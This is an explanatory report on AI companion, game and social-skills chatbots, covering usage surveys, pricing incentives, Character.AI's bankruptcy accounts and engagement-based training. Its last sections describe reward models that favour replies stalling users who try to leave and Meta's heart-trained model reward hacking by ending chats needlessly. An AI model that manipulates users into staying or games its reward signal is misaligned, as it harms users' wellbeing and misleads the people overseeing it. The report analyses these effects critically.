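# AI companions and characters in entertainment, games and social-skills training: engagement incentives and risks

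## What companion and persona products are and how they work

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people design or use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Companions are one kind of persona product, an AI product whose selling point is a character or personality. Other examples include the villain on a role-play site, the game character who answers in free speech, and the practice partner for a difficult conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes companions, which are for sustained social and emotional interaction, from assistants, which answer questions and help with separate tasks. Developers make a similar distinction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta built the social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, contrasts the usual assistant, which people expect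 to be knowledgeable and truthful, with systems designed for engaging, human-like conversation.

Users often ignore the line between general assistants and dedicated companion apps. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US poll from May 2026, 83% of those classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and only 8% had used Character.AI, the best-known dedicated service. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that the companies behind general assistants call companion-like use rare. Both can be true, because a small share of a very large user base may still outnumber everyone on a specialised app. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compared highly engaged ChatGPT and Replika users, found that the Replika users were generally more positive about AI and the ChatGPT users more cautious.

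The history starts with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It matched typed sentences against scripted patterns and turned them back into questions, and users could easily detect its limits. In 2014 Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China, a chatbot with a young woman's persona, designed for long, friendly conversation. Replika followed in 2017 and gave each user a single companion to name and shape. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in 2022, let users write characters and share them. By then large language models were replacing scripts and stock replies, so conversations could continue without obvious repetition. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) cites company figures of over 30 million registered Replika users by August 2024 and over 20 million Character.AI users in March 2024. Large platforms then entered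 the market. Meta opened its characters to the public on 29 July 2024, and xAI was rolling out companions in July 2025, as MediaPost noted in *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*.

### How a product makes one reply

Suppose a user types "I'm back. The exam was awful." Several pieces of software handle that message before an answer appears.

1. A safety filter checks the message. In Meta's system, automatic classifiers reject unsafe messages at this point.
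2. The product assembles the text that the language model will receive. Nie and colleagues list three parts: a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions, the character's own instructions, and the conversation so far. The character description is ordinary prose, with a name, some traits and directions on how to behave.
3. Many products add stored memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software saves facts or summaries from earlier sessions (the user has an exam on Friday and a sister called Ana) and inserts the relevant ones.
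4. The language model generates a reply, one fragment of a word at a time, as a likely continuation of all that text. Some companies generate several candidates and let a second model choose among them.
5. A safety filter checks the reply and can block it.
6. The product delivers the reply as text, or passes it to a speech generator or an animated avatar. Meta's model can also trigger a picture that the user never requested, when it predicts that an image would enrich the conversation.

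The exchange then joins the conversation history, and the next message starts the process again.

The impression of one continuing person comes mainly from the conversation history and stored memory, although voice and avatar make the character more vivid. The language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the product feeds the saved text back to it. Without that text, the same model with the same character description would respond to a user of two years as if they were new. A company can replace the model and keep the character, though the character's manner may change. Meta deployed eight new model versions between August 2024 and April 2025, so someone who talked to one character throughout that period probably talked to several models.

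Users also help make a companion seem human through anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s, under the name "media equation", that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even when they know what a computer is. Designers can encourage the habit with a name, a face, a typing pause or a phrase such as "I missed you". Nguyen and colleagues warn that such design invites users to treat the system as a social actor and can lead them to trust it more than is warranted. Expectations also affect how people judge an AI. In an experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, people who had heard different accounts of an AI's motives rated its trustworthiness and effectiveness differently. In the Elon University poll, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about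 their well-being.

A user's attachment to a companion chatbot resembles what psychologists call a parasocial relationship. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term in 1956 for the bond that viewers felt with television performers who did not know they existed. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because they reply, drawing on what the user has told them, and users disclose more over time, much as they would in a friendship. The relationship is still one-sided in that the user has feelings and habits at stake, while the chatbot is a service that a company can alter or close. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

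### Three purposes

People want quite different things from this technology. In entertainment, they want amusement, and the conversation itself is the product. On Character.AI, the standard example, a user picks a detective, a pop star or a character that a stranger wrote, and improvises a scene with that character.

People use games to play, and a game's characters are one element alongside its rules, goals and other players. A character controlled by software is called a non-player character, or NPC. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader NPC to its shooter *Fortnite* that players could recruit to their squad and talk to aloud. A language model generated his answers, but the match ended whether or not players enjoyed talking to him.

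People use social-skills training products to get better at interacting with other people. Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, gives autistic users a remark that someone might make, lets them answer, and comments on whether the answer showed empathy. Axios compares this kind of use to training wheels, which implies that learners should eventually manage without the AI. Users of games and role-play sites aren't expected to do so. A training product works if skills practised with the AI carry over to interactions with people, an effect researchers call transfer.

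The categories overlap in use. One person in the survey by Liu and colleagues used chatbots to rehearse character dialogue for a *Dungeons & Dragons* game, and teenagers say they practise conversation on entertainment apps.

### How many people use them, and why

Recent US surveys give figures from 4% to 72%. The main sources for adults are the Elon poll and a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew survey, and *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives its exact figures by purpose. For teenagers, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 people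 of the same age. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) covers children as young as nine.

| Source | Group and date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | Same | Use them for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in six months, from amusement to romantic chat | 27% |
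| McClain and colleagues | US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Same | Have used them for casual conversation | 16% |
| Robb and Mann | US ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Have ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Use one daily | 13% |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Use one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
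| Common Sense Media | US ages 9–17 who use AI, March 2026 | Have practised conversations or social skills with it | 40% |

The estimates differ mostly because the surveys define use differently. Elon's 27% includes people who used a chatbot to entertain themselves, and 66% of that group had done so. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. The same calculation for discussing one's feelings gives about 9%, compared with Pew's 10% for emotional support. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well when they count the same thing. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) also shows a large difference by age, with adults under 30 using AI for emotional support at twice the rate of adults overall.

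The figures for teenagers look harder to reconcile, since 72% had used an AI companion in spring 2025 but only 64% told Pew that autumn that they used chatbots at all. The 72% comes from Robb and Mann, who gave respondents a broad definition. It covered chatting about one's day or "anything on your mind" and included ChatGPT when used as a companion. Of their respondents, 46% viewed companions as tools or programs. In both surveys, the figure for emotional support was 12%. The 72% is best read as the share of teenagers who have tried something of this kind, not the share who have a relationship with a chatbot.

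Question format also affects how surveys count uses. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* let teenagers select several uses, while *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) asked users of character chatbots to choose one primary use from productivity, entertainment, social or curiosity. Someone who started for fun and continued for comfort is counted under both uses in the first survey but only one in the second. Company records could resolve some of this uncertainty, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have little access to real conversations.

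Liu and colleagues surveyed 404 adults from an online research panel, nearly all in the United States, who had used a companion chatbot weekly for at least a month. The most common products were Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Respondents' most common reasons for starting were curiosity about the technology (30.9% of responses) and entertainment (26.4%), followed by creative activities (17.8%), companionship (12.2%) and better social skills (7.2%). Among reasons for continuing, curiosity fell to 20.9% and companionship to 9.9%. Sessions were mostly short. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, an article on the survey, reports that 42% of users logged on a few times a week and 15% every day.

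These numbers are some evidence that the typical user is not a lonely person looking for a partner, but they have limits. The percentages appear to be shares of all the answers given, so if respondents could pick more than one, more than 12% of them came for company. People may also find curiosity easier to admit than loneliness. And the sample includes many users of My AI, a general chatbot inside a messaging app, so it may not be representative of devoted Replika users.

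### Measures of use

Companies track their users with a few standard measures. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured by days active, messages sent and time spent. Retention is the share of users still active a given number of days after they start. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 June and 200 of them use it on 1 July, its 30-day retention is 20%. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. With a steady churn of 8% a month, the average subscription lasts about 12.5 months (1 divided by 0.08), so even a small fall in churn raises revenue for a company that charges by the month.

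A common way to estimate how often people use an app is to divide its daily users by its monthly users. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users worldwide. The ratio is about 24%, equivalent to each monthly user opening an app on seven days out of thirty.

Meta's team measures engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in a test period on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the test, including people who never used the product. Depth is the total amount of use divided by the number of people who used the product. Suppose a one-week test has four people. One is active on all seven days and sends 180 messages, one is active on three days and sends 20, and two stay away. Breadth is 36% and depth is 100 messages. If the lighter user had also stayed away,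 breadth would fall to 25% but depth would rise to 180 messages, even though nobody sent more.

A few heavy users greatly raise averages like these. Nguyen and colleagues examined donated chat logs from 130 Character.AI and Replika users and found a mean of 439 conversational turns per user but a median of 47. None of these measures shows whether people benefited from the use. An evening of enjoyable role-play can produce the same message count as one of compulsive checking, and churn includes learners who stop because the practice worked as well as disappointed customers.

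## How each way of charging rewards a different kind of use

Every reply uses computing time, so a longer conversation always costs the company more. Whether it also brings in more income depends on how the company charges. Companies charge for persona products in five main ways, often in combination.

A subscriber pays the same amount each month whether they talk for two hours or two hundred. The company earns nothing more that month from an extra hour, which costs it a little to provide, so it gains only if that hour makes the subscriber more likely to renew. Gyms also charge a fixed fee, and their most profitable members pay every month but rarely turn up. A companion app can't rely on such customers as much, because someone who has stopped talking to a companion has little reason to keep paying for it.

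Advertisers pay according to how many people see or tap their advertisements, and longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. An extra hour of use is therefore profitable as long as its advertisements bring in more than the computing costs. The app can earn this money from users who pay nothing and feel no loyalty to it, but only while they are using it.

In-app purchases are payments for extras, such as a picture, an outfit for an avatar or access to a better model. Conversation costs the company money until it leads to a sale, so the company profits when a user wants an extra enough to pay for it. An app can also sell conversation itself, such as extra messages after a daily limit. Each further hour then earns money directly, and the company gains from a limit that interrupts people just when they want to go on.

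Games and courses are often sold for a one-off price. Once the buyer has paid, every further hour of use costs the seller money. The seller still wants satisfied customers who recommend the product or buy the next one, but has no financial reason to keep them talking after they have got what they came for.

A school, clinic or employer may instead buy a licence for its students, patients or staff. If the fee is fixed, extra hours of use again only add to the supplier's costs. The purchaser, not the user, decides whether to renew, so the supplier's incentives depend largely on what the purchaser checks. A school that renews based on log-in figures gives the supplier a reason to raise log-ins, while one that checks whether pupils handle conversations better gives it a reason to teach that skill.

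Many companies also let people chat for free. Without advertisements, these users bring in no revenue. A company may accept the expense because some of them will subscribe later, or because a large audience attracts investors.

### What a user is worth

Companies compare these arrangements by estimating lifetime value, the total profit they expect from one user before that user leaves. The simplest version is:

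lifetime value = monthly margin / (1 − monthly retention)

The monthly margin is a user's monthly revenue minus the cost of serving them. Dividing it by the denominator, monthly churn, multiplies it by the average stay in months. If monthly retention is r, the average stay is 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r) months, or five months at 80% retention. The formula is undiscounted, so it counts a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today.

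The figures below are illustrative and describe no real company. Serving a user costs 0.05 dollars an hour throughout.

| Income | Hours a month | Monthly retention | Monthly margin | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $10 a month | 40 | 80% | $8.00 | $40 |
| Same, with twice the hours | 80 | 80% | $6.00 | $30 |
| Same, with higher retention too | 80 | 85% | $6.00 | $40 |
| Advertising at $0.08 an hour, no subscription | 40 | 80% | $1.20 | $6 |
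| Same, with twice the hours | 80 | 80% | $2.40 | $12 |

Doubling a subscriber's hours cuts their value by a quarter, from 40 dollars to 30. Retention has to rise from 80% to 85% to bring it back to 40, so each extra monthly hour must add an eighth of a percentage point to retention to cover its cost. If retention rose to 85% with no extra hours, the subscriber would be worth about 53 dollars. The ideal customer for a subscription seller is therefore someone who is very reluctant to leave but doesn't talk especially much.

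With advertising, a user who spends twice as many hours is worth twice as much, even if retention stays the same. Higher retention also adds value (at 85%, the 40-hour user would be worth 8 dollars instead of 6). A company that sells subscriptions therefore gains more from users' attachment than from their hours, while one that sells advertising gains from every extra hour.

An advertising-funded user would have to talk for about 267 hours a month, or nearly nine hours a day, to match the subscriber's 8-dollar margin. A company with both kinds of user earns far more by turning a free user into a subscriber than from any realistic increase in the time that user spends talking, so even an app full of advertisements has a strong reason to make people feel that the relationship is worth paying for.

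The seller of a fixed-price course earns nothing extra by holding learners back so that they keep using it. If the course costs 60 dollars, the seller keeps 59 dollars from a learner who practises for 20 hours and 58 dollars from one who needs 40. That difference is too small to make the seller rush learners.

The formula makes two simplifications that affect this result. It leaves out the cost of attracting a user. If a company spends 35 dollars on marketing per subscriber, the fall from 40 dollars to 30 turns a profit into a loss. The formula also assumes that the same share of users leaves every month, but many people drop an app in the first weeks and the rest stay much longer.

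Heavy users tend to renew their subscriptions, but that may be because people who like a product both use it more and keep paying for it. If extra conversation makes users more loyal, a subscription company has reason to prolong sessions too. If it doesn't, longer sessions waste the company's money. A company can find out by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and comparing renewals. But that test takes at least a month, while message counts are available the same day, so a product team may end up trying to increase time spent even when the company's income depends on users' attachment.

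### Three purposes compared

Entertainment, gaming and social-skills training tend to have different payers, so a user leaving can mean different things to the company.

| | Entertainment | Games | Social-skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | Subscribers, advertisers and buyers of extras | Players, through the price of the game or purchases inside it | Learners, or a school, clinic or employer |
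| What counts as success for the user | Enjoyable conversation | A better game | Easier dealings with people, without the AI |
| What a departing user means to the firm | Lost income from a subscriber or an advertising audience, but a saving if the user paid nothing | Little loss after a one-off sale, but lost future sales where the game sells items | A loss under a monthly subscription, and possibly a success under a fixed price or a licence |

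The conflict between a user's success and a company's income is sharpest in social-skills training. Suppose a practice app charges 10 dollars a month. A learner who gains confidence and leaves after three months pays 30 dollars, while one who is still struggling after a year has paid 120. With a one-time price, the company would earn the same from both. A monthly subscription can still suit an honest company, since learners who improve may recommend the app, but recommendations are a weaker and slower reward than another month's fee.

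In entertainment the conflict is less obvious, because someone who enjoys a role-play and returns the next evening is getting what they paid for. But income is no better than a message count for telling enjoyment from compulsion. In games the character's effect on income is mostly indirect. Players don't pay for each line Darth Vader speaks, so his conversation earns money only if it helps sell the game or keeps people playing it.

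The way a company charges is a better guide to what it will encourage than its description of the product, since a product's purpose doesn't determine how the company charges for it. A teenager may use an advertising-funded role-play site to rehearse a difficult conversation, but the site earns from their time as it does from anyone else's. A company that sold companionship at a one-off price would have less reason to prolong its use than a training company that bills by the month.

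### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI offers an unusually detailed test because its finances became public in court. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case 26-11603). Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The chief executive, Colin Adams, set out the company's finances in a sworn declaration, which Koebler (2026) reported on for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

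The product was a success by the usual measures of engagement. Adams stated that it had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that Adams wrote of "tens of millions" of users elsewhere in the declaration. He also did not specify whether the two-hour average dates from before or after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s, a change that began in October 2025. A company looking for a buyer also has a reason to report a large audience.

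The financial results were much less impressive. Rijo reports the subscription and advertising income stated in the declaration. *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* (Landymore, 2026) gives total revenue and costs for 2026, and *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) repeats Koebler's figures for computing in earlier years.

| Dollars a month | Earlier | 2026 |
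|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 0.6 million (January 2024) | 2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising | 0.5 million (July 2025) | 2.5 million (August) |
| All revenue | 2.8 million (December 2025) | 5.3 million (August) |
| Computing | 13.8 million (2024), 10 million (2025) | 7.0 million (average, January to August) |
| Salaries | | 2.5 million (average, January to August) |
| Operating loss | | 8 to 9 million (August) |

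The 2026 averages are based on eight-month totals of $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for salaries. In August the company took in about 44 cents per monthly user, less than the roughly 58 cents it spent on computing, even before salaries.

According to Koebler, the company partly blamed legal costs but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them. Computing and salaries alone came to about 9.5 million dollars a month, some 4 million more than August's revenue. That shortfall accounts for roughly half of the monthly loss.

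Only a small minority of users subscribed. At the worked example's price of ten dollars a month, 2.8 million dollars would mean 280,000 subscribers, about 2% of monthly users. The other 98% talked for free, and the company showed them no advertisements until mid-2025. So for most of the company's life, an extra hour from a typical user cost it money and brought in none.

Advertising only partly changed this. By August 2026 it brought in almost half of all revenue but covered only about 36% of average computing costs. Those costs included training models, so an extra hour of chat cost less than the average. Even so, advertising paid for the conversations that carried it only if serving replies made up no more than about 36% of the computing bill.

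The Autonomy Institute's estimates for companion apps in general imply that about a quarter of monthly users are active on a given day. If that ratio holds for Character.AI, its users spent about 180 million hours on the app in August. Computing would then have cost roughly 4 cents an hour, compared with 5 cents in the worked example, and advertising would have earned roughly 1.4 cents, compared with 8. If all 12 million monthly users were on the app for two hours every day, both hourly figures would be about a quarter as large, and advertising would cover the same share of the computing cost.

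### How the company responded

Under this pressure Character.AI cut the cost of each hour and tried to earn more from it. Bot Mutiny quotes Adams as saying that the company moved to cheaper processors, cut staff, and adapted open-weight models (which anyone may download and modify) instead of developing its own from scratch. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions and advertising account for all of August's 5.3 million dollars, so the purchases either earned very little or are included in the subscription figure.

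404 Media reported in May 2026 that the app had replaced several popular models, and one user called the new one "lobotomized". The app also carried many more advertisements. Landymore adds that the company tightened its limits on use. These limits are consistent with a service that loses money on most conversations, since a company that profited from every additional hour would have little reason to impose them. The company may have added the advertising to make long sessions profitable.

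The accounts are therefore evidence against a simple version of the engagement argument, in which companion companies grow rich by keeping people talking, but Character.AI could still have had reason to keep them talking. Investors valued the company at 1 billion dollars in 2023, although subscriptions were still bringing in only 0.6 million dollars a month at the start of 2024. The investors were probably paying for the size of the audience and the technology, in the hope of profits later. A start-up in that position can gain from heavy use while losing money on every hour of it, as long as investors keep covering the losses. The lawsuits over harm to young users, which a later section discusses, mostly concern conversations from those years.

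Character.AI's bankruptcy does not settle whether AI companions can make money. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the mobile revenue of AI companion apps at 150 million dollars in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of the same quarter of 2023. If Character.AI's revenue rose steadily between December and August, the best-known app in the field took in no more than about a tenth of that sum. The other apps may also be losing money despite their revenue. But an app with cheaper models and a larger share of paying users could do well with much less engagement. Large platforms can also run companions at a loss, and Koebler's article notes that Meta and Google can cover such costs with advertising income from elsewhere.

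It is unclear whether Character.ai was insolvent when it filed for bankruptcy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, reports that the company had about 59.4 million dollars in the bank when it filed, enough for roughly seven months at its current losses. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report, says the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between 50 and 100 million dollars, so either could have been larger. Strong engagement had not made the company profitable, and it sought a buyer before the cash ran out. In its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if no suitable bid arrived.

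### The sale

Disney made the opening bid of 20 million dollars. The money was for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney wanted the people who had built the app, not the app itself, and Rijo found that 66 of the 86 full-time employees had accepted jobs at Disney.

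A separate bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed in November, opened at 10 million dollars for the app itself. The judge made Character.AI disclose who was behind the bidder, and it was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

The company announced the outcome on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won the licence for 20 million dollars. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Its bid was worth over 32 million dollars, including 24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The platform sale includes adult users' accounts and chat histories, but the company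 has promised to exclude those of under-18s. The sale is not yet final. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected over user data, and the court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both deals around 31 December 2026.

The price of the platform equals about six months of revenue at August's rate, or less than 3 dollars per monthly user. Buyers in a bankruptcy auction expect a low price, and this buyer is taking on an app that has lost most of its staff and attracted regulators in several places. Even so, Disney agreed to pay more than half the platform's price for a licence that came with no users. The new owner plans to keep the service running, so it must close the gap between what conversations cost and what they earn. More subscribers would help without any increase in the time users spend on the app. Cheaper replies and more advertisements would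 also help, and both would make longer sessions more profitable than they were for Character.AI.

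## Training a model on what keeps users talking

A company that wants people to stay longer or come back more often can write a more appealing character. It can also train the language model on records of what users did in earlier conversations.

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good replies. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators compare pairs of replies. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply and can score millions of replies that no person has read.

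Users of a live app give feedback by writing back or leaving, tapping a heart, or pressing a button to get a different reply. The company already has records of these actions, so the data costs it almost nothing. But the data doesn't measure whether what users did was good for them.

### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how the company trained its chatbots to hold users' attention. They considered paid annotators too slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could easily judge how engaging a reply was. So they used behaviour instead. Their main measure was mean conversation length:

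MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every session C in D

Here D is a set of sessions, |D| is the number of sessions, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in one session. Three sessions of 3, 10 and 47 messages have a mean length of 20.

Chai's method had three steps.

1. The team took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on novels and other literature. Ordinary conversation data had produced bland replies.
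2. They labelled replies from past conversations according to what the user did next. They then trained a reward model, a version of the small language model GPT-2, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, with N equal to 4.

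The most important label recorded whether the conversation continued. In a conversation with L replies, reply number i gets the label y:

y = 1 if i ≤ L − K
y = 0 if i > L − K

K is the number of messages the user must still send for a reply to count as engaging, so the last K replies in a conversation get a 0. (The formula as printed in the paper puts one reply in both the engaging and non-engaging groups, but the text makes this rule clear.) A reply counts as good if the user kept writing, and nobody judges whether it was kind, true or well written.

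The team also tried two other labels, one based on whether the user had pressed the button for a different reply and the other on star ratings. The ratings were of limited use, perhaps because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

### An example: going to bed

Suppose a user types "I should go to bed." The chatbot writes three candidate replies, and the reward model estimates how likely the user is to write again after each. The replies and scores here are invented.

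| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well. I hope tomorrow goes better." | 0.15 |
| "Good night! What time do you have to be up?" | 0.45 |
| "Already? I was about to tell you what I found in the attic." | 0.70 |

The app sends the reply about the attic, although no one at the company told the chatbot to keep people awake. In past conversations, users tended to answer unfinished stories but not farewells, and the reward model learned this pattern.

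The labelling rule marks the last reply of every conversation as a failure, whatever the user's reason for leaving. Someone who quits out of boredom and someone who goes to bed content after a kind "good night" produce the same 0. Because a graceful goodbye is often the last reply, a reward model trained on those labels will tend to score it low. This is an inference from the rule, since Irvine and colleagues did not study farewells. The label for rejected replies does not penalise goodbyes in this way, because someone on the way to bed has little reason to ask for a different one. The next section covers an audit of how companion apps respond to farewells.

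Best-of-N selection can greatly change what users see without changing the chatbot's model. Suppose one in ten candidate replies is an attempt to delay the user, and the reward model always ranks such replies first. These attempts then make up 1 − 0.9^N of the replies sent, which is 34% with four candidates and 81% with sixteen.

Computing costs and delays limit how far a company can take this. Chai stayed with four candidate replies, although it found that sixteen made conversations about 14% longer. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the computing needed for a reply, and one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

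### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai evaluated its reward models with A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of its product and comparing the results. The reward models lengthened conversations by as much as 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Using ten times as much labelled data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times larger added about 5.

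Irvine and colleagues wrote that the longer conversations "translate" into higher retention, but their most informative test suggests a weaker connection. For thirty days, they compared chatbots using three different reward models with one that used none, assigning a separate group of new users to each.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
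|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring that to about 13%.

The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. The label for replies that users rejected raised retention about twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. The margins of error on retention, about 4.5 points either way, are too small to explain that difference, but they leave it unclear how much the combined label adds. The label for rejected replies therefore looks like the better choice for a company that depends on subscriptions.

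The evidence comes from tests Chai ran on its own app, and the paper still has placeholders ("X%") where some results should be. But Chai randomly assigned users to large groups, so the tests are unusually direct evidence that training a model on users' behaviour changes how users behave.

Chai kept using the method. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the reward model to three small chatbots, and the app picked one of them at random for each reply. In A/B tests, the mixture beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computing per reply. The researchers called retention the industry standard, but their main objective was the average time a visiting user spent on the app.

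### Training on hearts

Meta tried a different signal on its general assistant, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples.

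They chose hearts partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to return. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation comes from people who chose to tap a heart, and it may not hold once a model has been optimised to collect hearts.

Meta used reinforcement learning to change the chatbot's model itself, which Chai's 2023 system did not do. The team combined three reward models, fixing the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety and varying only the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

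| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% rise in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 128, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score of Meta's model.

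The new models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were not longer. They also said goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. With the weight at 0.3, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's gibberish with a new goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward (here, hearts) without achieving what it was meant to stand for (user satisfaction).

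Chai and Meta both wanted satisfied users who returned, but they trained on signals that reward opposite behaviour at the end of a conversation. Chai's continuation label marks the last reply as a failure, which favours a chatbot that tries to keep the user from leaving. Meta used heart reactions, and because these cluster on the last reply, they favour a chatbot that is effusive and quick to end the conversation. Both of Meta's heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

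Meta AI is a general assistant, but the experiment is relevant to companions because hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it tended to score refusals low even when refusing was right. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct for that. They suggested that a future system count hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

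### Meta's social characters

For the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta mostly used annotators' judgements as the reward. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model, seven built before the public launch and eight deployed after it. The goal was to raise engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much active users used them). To test a version, Meta typically gave it to 10% of users for a week, gave the existing model to another 10%, and calculated the lift:

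lift = 100 × (average in the test group / average in the control group − 1)

Breadth and depth each rose in seven of the eight tests after launch, though not the same seven, and some of the smaller gains could have been chance. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, with version 14, and 19.4% in depth, with version 13. Each version was tested against the one before it, so the gains could build on each other. Not all the gains came from better conversation. Version 10, which raised breadth by 2.1%, introduced pictures that users had not asked for, along with other changes.

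Trained annotators supplied the main reward. They read the character's description and the conversation so far, compared two possible replies, and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model to give each reply a score, using a standard formula for turning scores into preferences:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance.

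Meta also built models that predicted what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and "good night" are common, so the signal rewarded flattery much as hearts had rewarded farewells. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to an answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, which favoured wordy answers over useful questions. Meta used predictions of continued chat and thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

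Annotators' preferences are less noisy than raw behaviour, but they don't necessarily protect users. The annotators were choosing the more engaging reply, and because judging conversations is their job, they don't risk losing sleep or becoming attached as users can.

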